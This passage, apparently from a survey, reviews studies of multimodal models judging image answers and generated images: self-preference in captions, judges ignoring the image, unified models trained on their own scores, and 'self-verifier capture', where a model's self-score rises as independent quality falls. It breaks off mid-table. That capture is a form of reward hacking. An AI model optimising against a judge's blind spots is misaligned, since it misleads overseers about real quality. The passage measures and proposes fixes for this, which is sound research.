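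Checking can help on ordinary images. In *When to Rethink* (2026), a separate judge model decided whether to keep each answer from Qwen2.5-VL or have the model try again. Accuracy rose on all three benchmarks, and stronger judges raised it more. But the judge was external, so part of the benefit may come from it not making the same errors as the generator, as in the cross-family results for text.

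Results are mixed when models judge their own answers. In *Aha Moment Revisited*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) had six small vision-language models answer geometry questions about diagrams. Five of the models had been through reasoning training. Each model produced four answers and chose the best. Choosing this way raised R1-VL-7B's accuracy from 39.7% for a single answer to 44.6%, but lowered VLAA-Thinker-3B's from 44.2% to 27.5%. For four of the six models, a majority vote was more accurate than the model's own choice. Wu and colleagues also report that the models were better at checking answers without the image. Their geometry results support the weaker claim that the models got little from the diagram when checking, since removing it raised accuracy for two models and lowered it by less than a point for each of the other four.

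### Judges that prefer their own descriptions

Longer answers allow a different kind of favouritism, since a judge can respond to style as well as content. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 multimodal models caption 4,500 photographs and score one another's captions. They adjusted the scores for how generous each judge was and how well each model's captions scored overall. All 12 models still rated their own captions higher than the average judge did, with or without human captions for comparison.

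In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro described some wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't in the photograph. Gemini gave this caption full marks, while most of the other judges scored it below their usual averages. Koyama and colleagues suggest that a model tends to favour text to which it assigns high probability, as it does to text it wrote itself. Related models also tended to favour one another's captions, so a second judge from the same family may not be independent. A panel of five models from several developers removed nearly all of the bias.

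The adjusted scores show how consistently a judge stands out, but not how many points it adds. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), eleven vision-language models graded conversations about images, and after similar adjustments every one favoured itself, by an average of 2.6 points out of 100. The weakest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, favoured itself by 12.9 points. The judges' general leniency varied by 32 points, so whether a judge was strict or lenient usually mattered more than whether it was grading its own work.

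Self-preference may disappear when the judge has a correct answer to compare against. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) had judges from three companies grade five recent models on visual puzzles, using the same reference answers and marking instructions, and found no sign that judges favoured their own company's models. References didn't remove the bias in captions, perhaps because a reference caption is only one of many good descriptions, whereas these puzzles have definite answers.

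### Contradictions that a judge can see and still miss

A judge can also approve a false description that it didn't write. In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) changed one visible fact, such as a colour or a count, in a correct answer and left the reasoning intact. They asked judges to choose between the two versions, and separately asked them about the changed fact.

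Qwen2.5-VL-7B preferred the false version in 30.5% of cases. In 14.0% of all cases it had also misread the image, but in the other 16.4% it answered the direct question correctly and still chose the version that contradicted its answer. A model trained specifically as a judge erred less often, in 23.5% of cases, but it too had read the image correctly in more than half of its errors. BAGEL showed a similar weakness with its own pictures. Training the specialised judge on altered answers reduced its error rate to 14.3%, so this weakness is at least partly correctable.

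*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) used a cruder test. In it, 26 judges scored answers to questions about images, first with the original image and then with a black rectangle or an unrelated picture in its place. A judge that relied on the image should lower its score sharply after the change. The table shows the drop in scores as a share of the largest possible drop.

| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image |
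|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 68.0% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 33.6% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 19.2% | 29.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct | 8.2% | 20.8% |

Newer models have replaced these, but systems of similar age differed widely. GPT-5.1 barely changed most of its scores when there was nothing to see, while Gemini 3 Pro almost always detected this. A small Qwen3 model also did better than a much larger model from the previous generation. General capability is therefore a poor guide to whether a judge will check an answer against the picture.

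An answer's content can also distract the judge. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) shows that judges tend to prefer the more informative of two answers even when it contradicts the image. The paper reduces this bias by up to 17% by having the judge first write a version of the answers corrected against the image, then compare the originals with that version. Like MirageCheck, the method makes the judge record what the image shows before giving a verdict.

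### Whether the effect extends to generated images

Several studies have checked whether judge models favour image generators from their own company and found little sign of it. *MDMR-Bench* (2026) tests images made from several reference pictures. Replacing its Gemini judge with GPT-5.4 left the same three generators on top, two from Google and one from OpenAI. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) tests photographs to which generators have added fog, rain, snow or darkness. GPT-4o's scores for OpenAI's edits were within about a point of the average across judges, and Gemini's scores for Google's edits were below the average.

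*IGenBench* (2026), a benchmark of generated infographics, also reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Google's generators lower scores than two other judges did. Gemini also gave lower scores to other companies' generators, which weakens this evidence. For example, Gemini scored OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 at 0.47, while the other judges scored it at 0.57 and 0.52.

None of these comparisons tests the own-error effect. They use overall scores, which mix good pictures with faulty ones, so a judge could give its own company's generator a fair average while passing the faults the two share. A judge and generator from the same company also may not share weights. Chen and Pan come closer, because their unified models score their own pictures and outside scorers rate them for comparison. But they don't also have each model judge another model's faulty pictures. No published study seems to have tested the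 own-error effect on generated images.

The odds ratios from medical questions may not carry over to unified models that check their own images. In visual question answering, the first answer and the check both run from image to text through the same weights, so a misreading can easily affect both. A unified model generates from text to image and checks from image to text, sometimes with separate encoders or separate weights. If BAGEL leaves broccoli green because its generating half lost the word "pink", its understanding half has no reason to misread the broccoli as pink. The check could be more likely to repeat the error when the fault starts in something both halves use, such as a misread prompt in OmniGen2 or weak counting ability in a model like Janus-Pro.

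## Whether a model's own judgments improve its images

A judge that repeats some of its generator's errors can still be useful if it catches enough of the others. Several teams have tested this by having unified models score their own images, then using the scores to pick the best image or to train the part of the model that generates them. Each team also ran the benchmarks on its own method, so it matters what scored the results. If a benchmark's scorer resembles the judge used in training, part of the gain may come from shared preferences or blind spots.

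### Four kinds of verdict

The yes-or-no question that Han and colleagues used gives the least information. It can't rank two pictures that both get a yes, and it allows only one verdict on a prompt that may contain several requirements. Developers can get a finer score by using the probability of the word "yes" or by asking for a rating from 1 to 5.

Step-by-step checking splits the prompt into smaller questions, as LatentUM's reward does. If the score is the share of questions answered yes, a picture that meets three of four requirements gets 0.75.

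In region-level scoring, the model scores each part of the picture separately, so training can discourage a badly drawn kite without discouraging the beach below it.

The fourth method asks no question at all. It measures how probable the original prompt would be, according to the model, as a text to go with the picture. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Read It Back*, call this score SpectraReward. For a prompt x and an image y,

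R(x, y) = (1/N) Σ log p(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1}, y)

The sum runs over the N scored tokens of the prompt, and p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the image and the earlier tokens. The model generates no text, so the score involves no randomness.

Huang and colleagues tested the score on a counting error, using four pairs of images. The prompt asked for two cats, but the faulty images contained five. Most of the drop in probability was on the word "Two". When they replaced a guitar with a chair, the probability of "guitar" fell sharply.

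Such an error lowers R less when the prompt is long. Suppose the probability of "Two" falls from 0.4 to 0.04 and the probabilities of the other words stay the same. The logarithm falls by 2.3, which lowers R by 0.46 in a prompt of five tokens but by only 0.046 in a prompt of fifty, where small changes in the other words' probabilities could easily outweigh it. Huang and colleagues tried adjusting each token's score before averaging. One version helped slightly on long prompts, but every version lowered the GenEval score, so they kept the simple average.

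Some prompts are also easier to predict than others, whatever the picture shows. This doesn't matter when the pictures being compared all come from one prompt. Huang and colleagues train with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The model draws 16 pictures for each prompt, and each picture's influence on the training depends on its advantage:

advantage = (R − average R for the prompt) / (standard deviation of R for the prompt)

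If a prompt is easy to predict, all 16 scores rise by the same amount and the advantages stay the same.

However, R has no natural pass mark. It can rank 16 images generated from a prompt for nine kites, but it can't show whether any of them contains nine. It is therefore better suited to choosing among samples and to training than to a revision loop, which needs a stopping criterion. R also captures little of what a prompt implies but doesn't state. Huang and colleagues give the example of "hot coffee", where an image without steam may lose hardly any score.

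### Choosing the best of 20 pictures

The simplest test of a judge doesn't involve training the generator. Tian and colleagues at Apple and Fudan University compared ways for their model UniGen to choose among 20 of its own images. They then used GenEval to score the four it kept.

UniGen scored 0.74 on GenEval both without checking its images and with a yes-or-no check of whether each one matched the prompt. The yes-or-no verdicts were no better than picking at random. Using questions generated from the prompt by fixed rules raised the score to 0.75, but such rules work only on prompts with a simple, regular structure. The score reached 0.78 when UniGen generated and answered its own questions step by step.

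This comparison favours the step-by-step method, because UniGen had received extra training in it. The training used 20,000 questions about images, and Qwen2.5-VL supplied some of the answers. Other examples reused pictures that Tian and colleagues had selected with GenEval's own metrics, so GenEval's object detector influenced what the judge learned from, although the two are separate systems. On DPG-Bench, which was not used to select training pictures, step-by-step checking raised the score only from 85.02 to 85.19. DPG-Bench also has longer and more complex prompts, and Tian and colleagues blame errors in Qwen's labels for the weaker checking there.

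Learning to judge slightly lowered UniGen's accuracy on RealWorld-QA, a test of questions about photographs, from 59.0% to 56.7%. The same tuning also helped another model, Show-o, but raised its GenEval score only from 0.64 to 0.66.

### Training with region scores

A single score doesn't indicate which part of a picture the generating half should change. *SRUM* (Jin, Niu and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by having BAGEL score regions of its own pictures. BAGEL drew pictures for the training prompts of T2I-CompBench, and an outside model proposed boxes around the objects. BAGEL discarded boxes that didn't fit the prompt and scored each remaining region from −1 to 1, with a written reason. It also scored the composition of the whole picture, and the researchers rescaled that score to run from 0 to 1.

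The training multiplies the two scores and uses the product to weight the generator's error in each region. A further term, with a weight of 0.5, pulls the model towards the original picture everywhere. If both terms average over the picture in the same way, the total weight is

weight of a region = (global score × region score) + 0.5

When the global score is 0.8, a region that scored 0.9 has a weight of 1.22, and the model learns to reproduce it. A region that scored −0.5 has a weight of 0.1, so the model still learns to reproduce it, but weakly. Training pushes the model away from a region only if its score is below −0.625. SRUM therefore mostly teaches the model to copy good regions more strongly than bad ones.

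The paper's main result is a rise from 82.18 to 88.37 on T2I-CompBench, but this compares untrained BAGEL generating images directly with trained BAGEL writing out its reasoning first. Training raised the score from 82.18 to 86.55 without written reasoning and from 84.46 to 88.37 with it. Qwen2.5-VL, a different model from BAGEL, scored the images, but its task was similar to that of the judge that supplied the reward, and the training prompts came from the same benchmark.

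The gain was much smaller on GenEval, which uses an object detector that resembles the reward much less. The average across its six categories rose from 84.7% to 85.3%. The two benchmarks differ most clearly on counting. BAGEL's score for drawing the right number of objects rose from 70.40 to 78.52 on T2I-CompBench, but only from 81% to 83% on GenEval.

The SRUM paper also trains BAGEL on its own pictures without using the judge's scores, a control that Han and colleagues' study lacked. On T2I-ReasonBench, which tests prompts that need reasoning or knowledge, BAGEL scored 43.82 before training, 45.37 after training without the judge's scores and 46.75 after training with them. The judge's scores account for slightly less than half of the gain. On GenEval, training without them lowered the average to 83.0%, so they helped there mainly by preventing a loss. The method worked less well on BLIP3-o,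 whose T2I-CompBench score rose by about one point.

### A model that writes its own prompts

SRUM needed prompts from a benchmark, but in UniCorn, Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) had BAGEL write its own. The model played three roles. As proposer, it wrote 5,000 prompts in ten categories. As solver, it drew eight pictures for each prompt. As judge, it followed instructions written for the prompt's category, explaining its reasoning before scoring each picture from 0 to 10.

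The researchers then turned the results into four kinds of training example:

- Generation: draw a picture that the judge rated highly.
- Caption: recover the prompt from the best picture.
- Judgment: predict the judge's score and reasoning for a picture.
- Reflection: turn a low-rated picture into a high-rated one for the same prompt, given the judge's comments.

UniCorn raised BAGEL's score on T2I-CompBench from 82.2 to 88.5 and on GenEval from 78 to 82. BAGEL's text-rendering score on OneIG nearly doubled, from 24.4 to 46.8. T2I-CompBench uses a vision-language model to judge images in some categories or settings, but GenEval uses a detector with no obvious connection to the 0-to-10 scores that BAGEL assigned.

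The paper's most striking result came from leaving out some training examples. The table shows drawing ability on the short prompts of TIIF-Bench, which tests how well images follow instructions, and understanding on MME and MMBench, which test how well a model answers questions about images.

| Training examples | TIIF-Bench | MME perception | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original BAGEL) | 71.0 | 1685 | 84.6 |
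| All four kinds | 74.7 | 1660 | 84.1 |
| All except judgment | 74.2 | 1542 | 82.6 |
| All except generation | 73.4 | 1669 | 84.2 |
| Generation only | 72.3 | 311 | 24.3 |

After BAGEL was trained only on its own best images, its image generation improved slightly, but it could hardly answer questions about images. Its MMBench score was close to chance for four-option questions. A developer who tracked only image quality would have seen an improvement and missed that the model could no longer serve as a judge.

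*UniCorn* attributes this to a collapse of the model's internal representations. A simpler possibility is that BAGEL lost its tendency to answer in words because none of its training examples had a written answer. The collapse isn't inevitable. When the SRUM team trained BAGEL on its own pictures without scores, its MME perception score fell only from 1687 to 1682. The two training procedures must differ in some important way, perhaps in which weights they update or how strongly.

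UniCorn also tested whether BAGEL needed to be its own judge, by having Qwen3-VL-235B, a far larger model, construct the training data instead. BAGEL did nearly as well when it taught itself. The version trained on Qwen's data scored higher than the self-taught one on TIIF-Bench (74.4 against 73.8) and OneIG (44.9 against 42.6), but lower on WISE, a test of world knowledge (54 against 55).

The self-taught version did best on UniCycle, the team's own benchmark. In this test, a model draws a picture from a prompt and then answers questions about the picture. A language model compares the answers with the prompt. The original BAGEL got every answer right for 36.6% of prompts, the version with Qwen's data for 40.0%, and the self-taught version for 46.5%.

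However, UniCycle can't distinguish accurate drawing from matching errors in drawing and reading. If the prompt asks for three kites, a model that draws four and then counts three will pass, because the test doesn't check the picture independently. UniCorn's caption examples also train the model to recover the prompt from its own pictures, which is close to what UniCycle measures. The advantage may therefore come from BAGEL drawing more accurately, or only from it having learned to read its pictures as the prompts intended.

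*Ask, Solve, Generate*, by Thawkar, Venkatraman and colleagues (2026), has the model judge its images by comparing them with real photographs. The model captions a photograph, draws a new picture from the caption, and answers the same questions about both images. It earns one reward when its answers match and another when its caption of the new picture resembles the original caption. The photograph gives the model something to compare against that it didn't draw, but a model that misreads both images in the same way will still reward itself. The method raised GenEval scores by 3 points in each of three unified models with different designs, including BAGEL, which went from 82% to 85%.

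Scores from these papers are hard to compare directly. Untrained BAGEL scores 78 on GenEval in the UniCorn paper, 82 in *Ask, Solve, Generate*, and either 84.0 or 86.6 in *Read It Back*, depending on the resolution. These differences are as large as most of the gains from training, so only comparisons within a paper are informative.

### The probability of the prompt as a reward

*Learning to Generate via Understanding*, by a team that includes researchers at Baidu, uses a reward called GvU, the geometric mean of the probabilities of the prompt's tokens. If GvU and R cover the same tokens, GvU equals e raised to the power R, so the two rewards rank pictures for a given prompt in the same order.

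The team trained X-Omni, which combines a language model with a diffusion decoder, on 50,000 text prompts about objects, their number and their positions. Its GenEval score rose from 0.68 to 0.81. GenEval's detector doesn't resemble the reward, so the gain can't have come just from the model learning to make images that it scores highly itself. However, the training prompts cover the same kinds of content as the benchmark.

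GPT-4.1 scored the model's images on GenEval++, a harder version of GenEval with more objects per prompt, and the average rose from 0.282 to 0.404. Scores on prompts that combined position and number rose from 0.150 to 0.525, but scores on prompts that tested only number fell from 0.500 to 0.400. The scores move in steps of 0.025, which suggests 40 pictures per category, so the fall amounts to about four pictures. Counting on the original GenEval improved from 0.60 to 0.74, so there is no clear sign that the reward made counting worse overall.

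The team also tested the reward by deleting words about number, colour or position from the prompt, and the score for the same picture fell. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with two and five cats, because deleting words changes how predictable the rest of the text is. The score could therefore fall even if it didn't depend on the picture.

A less developed version of X-Omni gained more, going from 0.21 to about 0.50 on GenEval. It understood images about as well as the regular version but generated them far worse. The paper concludes that the reward is more useful when a model's understanding is further ahead of its generation. That would support the view that understanding can teach generation, but a model that starts at 0.21 also has many more easy errors to fix.

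### BAGEL as its own judge

None of these studies compared a model's own likelihood scores with those of many outside judges. Huang and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong, ByteDance and Peking University made that comparison in July 2026. They trained BAGEL repeatedly on the same set of prompts, changing only the model that computed the likelihood. They call the method Self-SpectraReward when BAGEL's own understanding half computes it. Each run generated about 195,000 pictures, over 380 steps with 32 prompts per step and 16 pictures per prompt.

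The table shows the results at a resolution of 512 by 512 pixels. The outside judges had between 4 billion and 235 billion parameters.

| Judge | GenEval | TIIF-Bench, short prompts | TIIF-Bench, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 84.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| BAGEL's understanding half | 89.5 | 85.1 | 84.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B, pretrained only | 88.7 | 84.3 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 88.3 | 85.2 | 84.8 |
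| Qwen3-VL 8B | 87.8 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 87.5 | 82.0 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 86.8 | 84.3 | 83.4 |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 84.9 | 78.5 | 79.9 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 84.5 | 80.4 | 80.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 83.6 | 83.1 | 83.0 |

On GenEval, BAGEL as a judge beat Qwen3-VL 30B by 1.2 points and the pretrained Gemma model by 0.8. Huang and colleagues report the 1.2-point figure as its lead over the best outside judge, because they treat Qwen3-VL 30B as the strongest overall. On TIIF-Bench, BAGEL was slightly behind Qwen3-VL 30B. Overall, BAGEL's own judgments seem to have worked about as well as the best outside ones, and better than those of a model with 235 billion parameters.

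The gains over untrained BAGEL are much larger than the differences among the top judges. On GenEval, counting rose from 74.1% to 84.4% and position from 71.0% to 81.5%. Part of the improvement may be recovery from a weakness at low resolution, since the overall GenEval score rose by 5.5 points there but by only 3.2 points, from 86.6 to 89.8, at 1024 by 1024 pixels.

An object detector scored GenEval and GPT-4.1 scored TIIF-Bench, and neither computes the likelihood of a prompt. Huang and colleagues also show what can happen when the reward and the scorer are the same. They trained another image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5, directly on GenEval's score. It reached 92.8 on GenEval, compared with 85.7 for a version trained on likelihood from an outside judge. But most of what it had learned was specific to GenEval. On the long prompts of TIIF-Bench, its score rose from 73.2 before training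 to 75.3, while the likelihood version scored 84.6.

### How the question changes the result

How the researchers extracted BAGEL's judgment mattered more than which of the better judges they used. The next table compares three rewards. Its last row matches the result for BAGEL as its own judge, so BAGEL presumably supplied the other two rewards too.

| Reward | GenEval | TIIF-Bench, short prompts | TIIF-Bench, long prompts |
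|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 84.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 77.7 | 67.5 | 76.0 |
| Probability of "yes" | 83.1 | 77.4 | 78.9 |
| Likelihood of the prompt | 89.5 | 85.1 | 84.3 |

Training on the ratings made BAGEL considerably worse. Training on the probability of "yes" had little effect, which fits UniGen's results with yes-or-no checks and BAGEL's tendency to approve its own faulty images. The likelihood score draws on the same knowledge of images in a form closer to captioning, without requiring a direct verdict. Its large gain in counting suggests that BAGEL's understanding half had information about number that such a verdict doesn't reveal.

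Judging images with a separate question for each requirement can also work well. Huang and colleagues trained BAGEL with the reward from *AlphaGRPO*, which splits a prompt into such questions. With the same training algorithm as Self-SpectraReward, BAGEL scored 88.0 on GenEval, 1.5 points below its score with Self-SpectraReward. With AlphaGRPO's original algorithm, it had scored 85.0. The algorithm also mattered when the reward came from BAGEL's own likelihood scores, with results ranging from 85.3 to 89.5 across three algorithms. Comparing two methods that use different algorithms therefore can't show which judge is better.

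### Why a small judge might match a large one

Huang and colleagues think that both the judge's size and its fit with the generator matter. BAGEL's two halves learned from the same data and use the same token vocabulary. The understanding half may therefore be well suited to judging the kinds of pictures the generating half produces, even if it is worse than Qwen3-VL at reading images in general.

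Their results with OmniGen2 support this. OmniGen2's understanding half has only 3 billion parameters, but training on its scores raised the model's average over four measures from 79.70 to 84.85. Training on Qwen3-VL 30B's scores raised it to 83.72. About three quarters of the difference between the two results came from the long prompts of TIIF-Bench. OmniGen2's generator learned to produce images from the understanding half's internal vectors, so a close fit between the two halves is plausible.

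BAGEL's result has other possible explanations. Huang and colleagues gave the judge features from both of BAGEL's image encoders. When they left out the features from the encoder used for generation, training reached only 87.8 on GenEval, the same as with Qwen3-VL 8B as the judge and lower than with two of the other outside judges. The lead on GenEval therefore depended on this extra input. It may have helped because it matched the generator, as the hypothesis predicts, or because it contained more visual detail.

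The outside judges may also have been poorly suited to the task. Most had been tuned to follow instructions, whereas the likelihood score needs a model that predicts captions well. The pretrained Gemma model did better than its instruction-tuned version on GenEval and on the short prompts. Huang and colleagues suggest that larger models may devote more of their capacity to reasoning and following instructions, which would help explain why the 235-billion-parameter judge did worse than the 30-billion-parameter one. BAGEL might be a good judge of any model's images for the same reason. The smallest differences may also be due to chance, since the table gives only one result for each judge.

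A crossed test would separate these explanations. BAGEL and OmniGen2 could each train once on scores from their own understanding half and once on scores from the other model's. If the fit between judge and generator matters, each model should improve more with its own half as the judge. If BAGEL's half is simply the better judge, both models should improve more with that half.

Training BAGEL on its own scores improved its images by an outside measure, so errors shared by the judge and the generator evidently didn't cancel the benefit in this setting. A judge that fits its generator closely should still be more likely to misread the same pictures. These shared errors could limit the benefit, because training can't correct a fault that leaves the likelihood of the prompt unchanged.

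### Muted colours and plain backgrounds

The instructions given to a judge can also cause faults. *UniEvo-VL* (Wu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) trained the image generator Qwen-Image-2512 on written criticism. If the prompt asks for two red cups and the picture has three, a critic points out the error and a language model rewrites the prompt to stress that there should be exactly two. A copy of the generator, called the teacher, receives the rewritten prompt. The generator receives only the original prompt and learns to match the teacher at each denoising step.

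The main critic was Qwen3-VL-8B, a separate model that did not change during training. It is an external judge by the definition used here, although Qwen-Image also uses a model from the Qwen-VL family to process its prompts. The score from GenEval's detector rose from 0.747 to 0.808 with this critic, and reached 0.882 with GPT-5.6-Luna, a stronger critic from OpenAI. A more capable judge may help more with written criticism than with likelihood scores, because written criticism requires it to diagnose a fault and propose a repair.

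On GenEval2, training with the Qwen critic lowered the score from 32.86 to 32.37. In a later experiment with a newer generator, Qwen-Image-2.1, the researchers kept only the rewritten prompts that led to a picture the critic accepted. The average GenEval2 score over three runs rose from 13.30 to 40.37. This gain was measured by GenEval2's scorer, Qwen3-VL-8B, which is closely related to the critic.

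Much of the gain also didn't require looking at an image. In one of the three runs, the researchers compared the method with a version in which the teacher's prompt came from an ordinary prompt-rewriting tool that had no access to the images. That version's score rose from 13.45 to 32.39, while the score of the version with criticism rose from 13.27 to 39.37. Judging the images therefore added about 7 of the 26 points.

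The trained generator also developed a style that nobody had requested. The UniEvo-VL paper reports that some images had muted colours and that plain, light backgrounds were common. It links this style to the critic's instructions, which encouraged realism. Training applies even a slight preference for restrained colour at every update, and the paper warns that such small biases could accumulate.

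The evidence for the drift is visual inspection, and the researchers didn't test the explanation by changing the instructions. The scores would not have revealed the drift. GenEval checks objects, colours, numbers and positions, so a plain background doesn't lower the score. Gemini's rating of the GenEval pictures' overall visual quality, a proxy for human preference, rose from 8.48 to 8.79 out of 10.

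## What happens to the judge during training

A developer who tests a judge before training tests it on the pictures the model makes at that point. Training then shifts the pictures toward whatever the judge rewards.

Suppose a model is told to draw three kites and makes 100 pictures. Sixty are right, and the judge accepts them all. It rejects 35 of the 40 wrong ones but accepts the other five, which show four kites, two of them overlapping. The judge is right about 95 pictures. Training makes accepted pictures more likely, and overlapping kites may be easier to draw than three separate ones. If the trained model makes 50 right pictures and 50 with overlapping kites, the judge accepts all 100. The model's own score, the share of pictures its judge accepts, has risen from 65% to 100%, while the share that are right has fallen from 60% to 50%. The judge's accuracy has fallen from 95% to 50%,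 even though its verdicts on the original pictures would be the same.

In October 2026, Chen and Pan showed that something like this happens in real unified models. In what they call self-verifier capture, the model's score for its own pictures rises while independent measures of their quality fall. They also tested whether training the generator can damage a judge that shares its weights.

### Two kinds of judge, frozen or shared

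The main experiments used Scale-RAE, a unified model with about 3.9 billion parameters that joins a small language model to a diffusion generator. The generator first produces a latent, a compressed set of numbers that a decoder can turn into a picture. Scale-RAE can judge the latent directly, which saves decoding time.

Chen and Pan compared two judges. The semantic judge is the language model, which reads the latent and the prompt and is asked whether they match. Its score is the strength of its "yes". The denoising judge also receives the prompt, but its score measures only how accurately the diffusion generator can remove noise added to the latent.

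Each judge came in a frozen and a shared version. For a latent z and a prompt x,

score from the frozen judge = R(z, x; W)

score from the shared judge = R(z, x; W + φ)

where W is the model's original weights and φ is the change that training has made to them. All four versions trained the same parts of the model in the same way. The frozen and shared versions of a judge differ only in whether the score includes φ.

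The method treats each score as a fixed number for a picture and makes higher-scoring pictures more likely. No step trains the judge to give higher scores. A shared judge changes only because training the generator changes weights that the judge also uses.

Chen and Pan trained each version five times, for 2,000 steps each time. At each step, the model generated 12 pictures for one caption from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. They tracked quality during training with a panel of three outside models that predict which pictures people prefer (HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward), and tested the final models on GenEval and DPG-Bench. None of these scores influenced training in this experiment. The table shows the changes from the original model, which scored 49.5% on GenEval.

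| Judge | Change in GenEval | Variety of pictures (original = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic, frozen | −7.6 points | 0.91 |
| Semantic, shared | −9.4 points | 0.85 |
| Denoising, frozen | −0.3 points | 0.60 |
| Denoising, shared | −0.2 points | 0.56 |

The semantic judge also lowered DPG-Bench scores, by 3.0 points when frozen and 3.9 when shared. With the denoising judge, the pictures became much more alike but matched their prompts about as well as before, so a loss of variety alone doesn't explain the semantic judge's failure. The denoising runs are a weak test of whether that judge is safer, because its score hardly rose (by 0.2 in the shared version, compared with 3.79 for the shared semantic judge), and training may never have optimized against it as strongly.

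### Blind spots in a fixed judge

A judge can fail even if it doesn't change during training. In all five runs with the frozen semantic judge, its score rose while the outside panel's fell.

The frozen judge did not get worse at its original task. Before training, Chen and Pan set aside 300 prompts, each with one matching latent and one mismatched one. The judge's ranking accuracy on this set, meaning the probability that it scores a matching latent above a mismatched one, was 0.812, where random guessing would give 0.5. It stayed at 0.812 throughout training because neither the judge nor the set changed.

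On the pictures the model was currently making, however, the rank correlation between the frozen judge's scores and the panel's fell from 0.76 to 0.18. A correlation of 1 means that they put the pictures in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. A developer who kept testing the judge on the original set would not have noticed that it had become nearly useless for the pictures it was scoring.

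Part of this fall may be statistical. If training pushes every picture's score towards the top of the judge's scale, the remaining differences between scores are small and noise can hide them more easily. But training uses only those differences, so the harm is the same whether or not the cause is statistical.

The pictures looked normal but got details of the prompt wrong. A cat that should have been facing a window faced the viewer, and a white truck became a van. Chen and Pan had three people compare pictures for 100 prompts without knowing which model had made them. When the raters had a preference, they chose the original model's picture as the better match for the prompt 67.9% of the time over the frozen-judge version and 74.1% over the shared one. They had no clear preference about how well the pictures were drawn. When they found the frozen-judge version less faithful, they most often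 blamed an action or pose (41% of cases) or a spatial relation (33%), and less often the number of objects (14%).

A common safeguard penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. It may not help much here, because the blind spots were among pictures that the original model could plausibly have made. By Chen and Pan's measure, the pictures at the end of training were less unusual than the oddest 5% of the original model's pictures.

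The paper tests seven strengths of this penalty with the shared judge, and none of the 35 runs both held the panel's score steady and learned enough. However, it measures learning by a large rise in the model's own score, which capture inflates. The strongest penalties did hold the panel's score steady in most runs, but the paper gives no GenEval scores for them. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that a strong penalty would allow some useful learning.

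### Damage through shared weights

When the judge shared weights with the generator, training also made it worse at its original task. Its ranking accuracy on the 300 prompts fell from 0.812 to a median of 0.630, with runs ranging from 0.610 to 0.669. The cases that matter most for self-verification are near misses, where the mismatched latent is almost right. On these, the median after training was 0.585, not far above chance.

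The difference in GenEval losses, 9.4 points against 7.6, is weak evidence of this damage by itself, because averages from similar sets of runs had standard errors of about a point. The ranking test is much clearer evidence, and so is the gap between the rise in the model's own score and the fall in the panel's. That gap was larger in all five shared runs than in any frozen run, which would have a 1 in 252 chance of happening if sharing made no difference. In a separate set of runs, the panel's score fell about twice as far with a shared judge as with a frozen one.

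The experiment shows that updating the generator damaged the judge, but not what changed inside the model. The weights that help draw a relation such as "left of" may also help recognise it, so training that distorts how the model draws the relation could also distort how it recognises it.

Training can change a judge that shares weights with the generator, but not always for the worse. When Han and colleagues trained Janus-Pro on pictures it had accepted, the verdicts that changed moved slightly towards those of a larger model. They had the model imitate a few thousand selected examples, whereas Scale-RAE was trained to raise a score at every step. Whether the judge improves or gets worse seems to depend on how the model is trained.

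### Refreshing the judge with its own labels

A frozen judge may go out of date, so Chen and Pan tried updating it on newer pictures over five rounds of 2,000 steps. Between rounds, they had the judge label the model's current pictures, trained the judge on those labels, and froze it again.

Each refresh raised the judge's agreement with the panel, but agreement fell again as the generator continued to change. The recoveries also became weaker. Across three runs, the median peak agreement fell from 0.50 after the first refresh to 0.19 after the fourth.

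This couldn't work for long because the labels came from the judge itself. If the judge counts four overlapping kites as three, it labels the picture as right, and training on that label reinforces the mistake. The new pictures show the judge what the generator now makes, but the labels add no outside information about which pictures are wrong. The temporary recovery may come from the correct labels, which could help the judge adjust to the look of the new pictures.

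The experiment didn't test refreshing the judge with labels from people or another model, so it is evidence against self-labelling but doesn't show whether a judge refreshed with better labels would keep up.

### Locking the judge and checking a few pictures

Chen and Pan's repair treats the two problems separately. Locking the judge stops the generator's training from altering it, and scores from the outside panel correct for the blind spots that remain. It works as follows:

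1. For the first 250 steps, the judge changes along with the generator. The system then saves a locked copy, which does all the later scoring.
2. The locked judge scores each latent four times, once as it is and once at each of three levels of added noise. The sum is the model's own score. A picture then has to keep matching the prompt under noise to score well.
3. The unlocked judge continues to change, and the system compares its score for each picture with the locked judge's. A growing gap between them is a sign that training is distorting the judge.
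4. When the gap is large by recent standards, the system decodes the three pictures whose scores the unlocked judge has inflated most and sends them to the outside panel.
5. The panel's scores replace the model's own for those three pictures. The system also uses them to estimate how far to correct the scores of the others.

At a coverage of 1/16, the system calls the panel at about a quarter of the steps and sends it 3 of the 12 pictures each time:

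1/4 × 3/12 = 1/16

Over the 1,750 steps after the lock, this comes to about 1,300 of 21,000 pictures.

The table compares this method with training on other judges. One is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a separate vision-language model that received every finished picture and answered the same question as the semantic judge. Show-o2, the second model, has a different design and started from a much higher score.

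| Judge used in training | Scale-RAE, GenEval | Scale-RAE, DPG-Bench | Show-o2, GenEval | Show-o2, DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49.5 | 76.9 | 73.0 | 85.0 |
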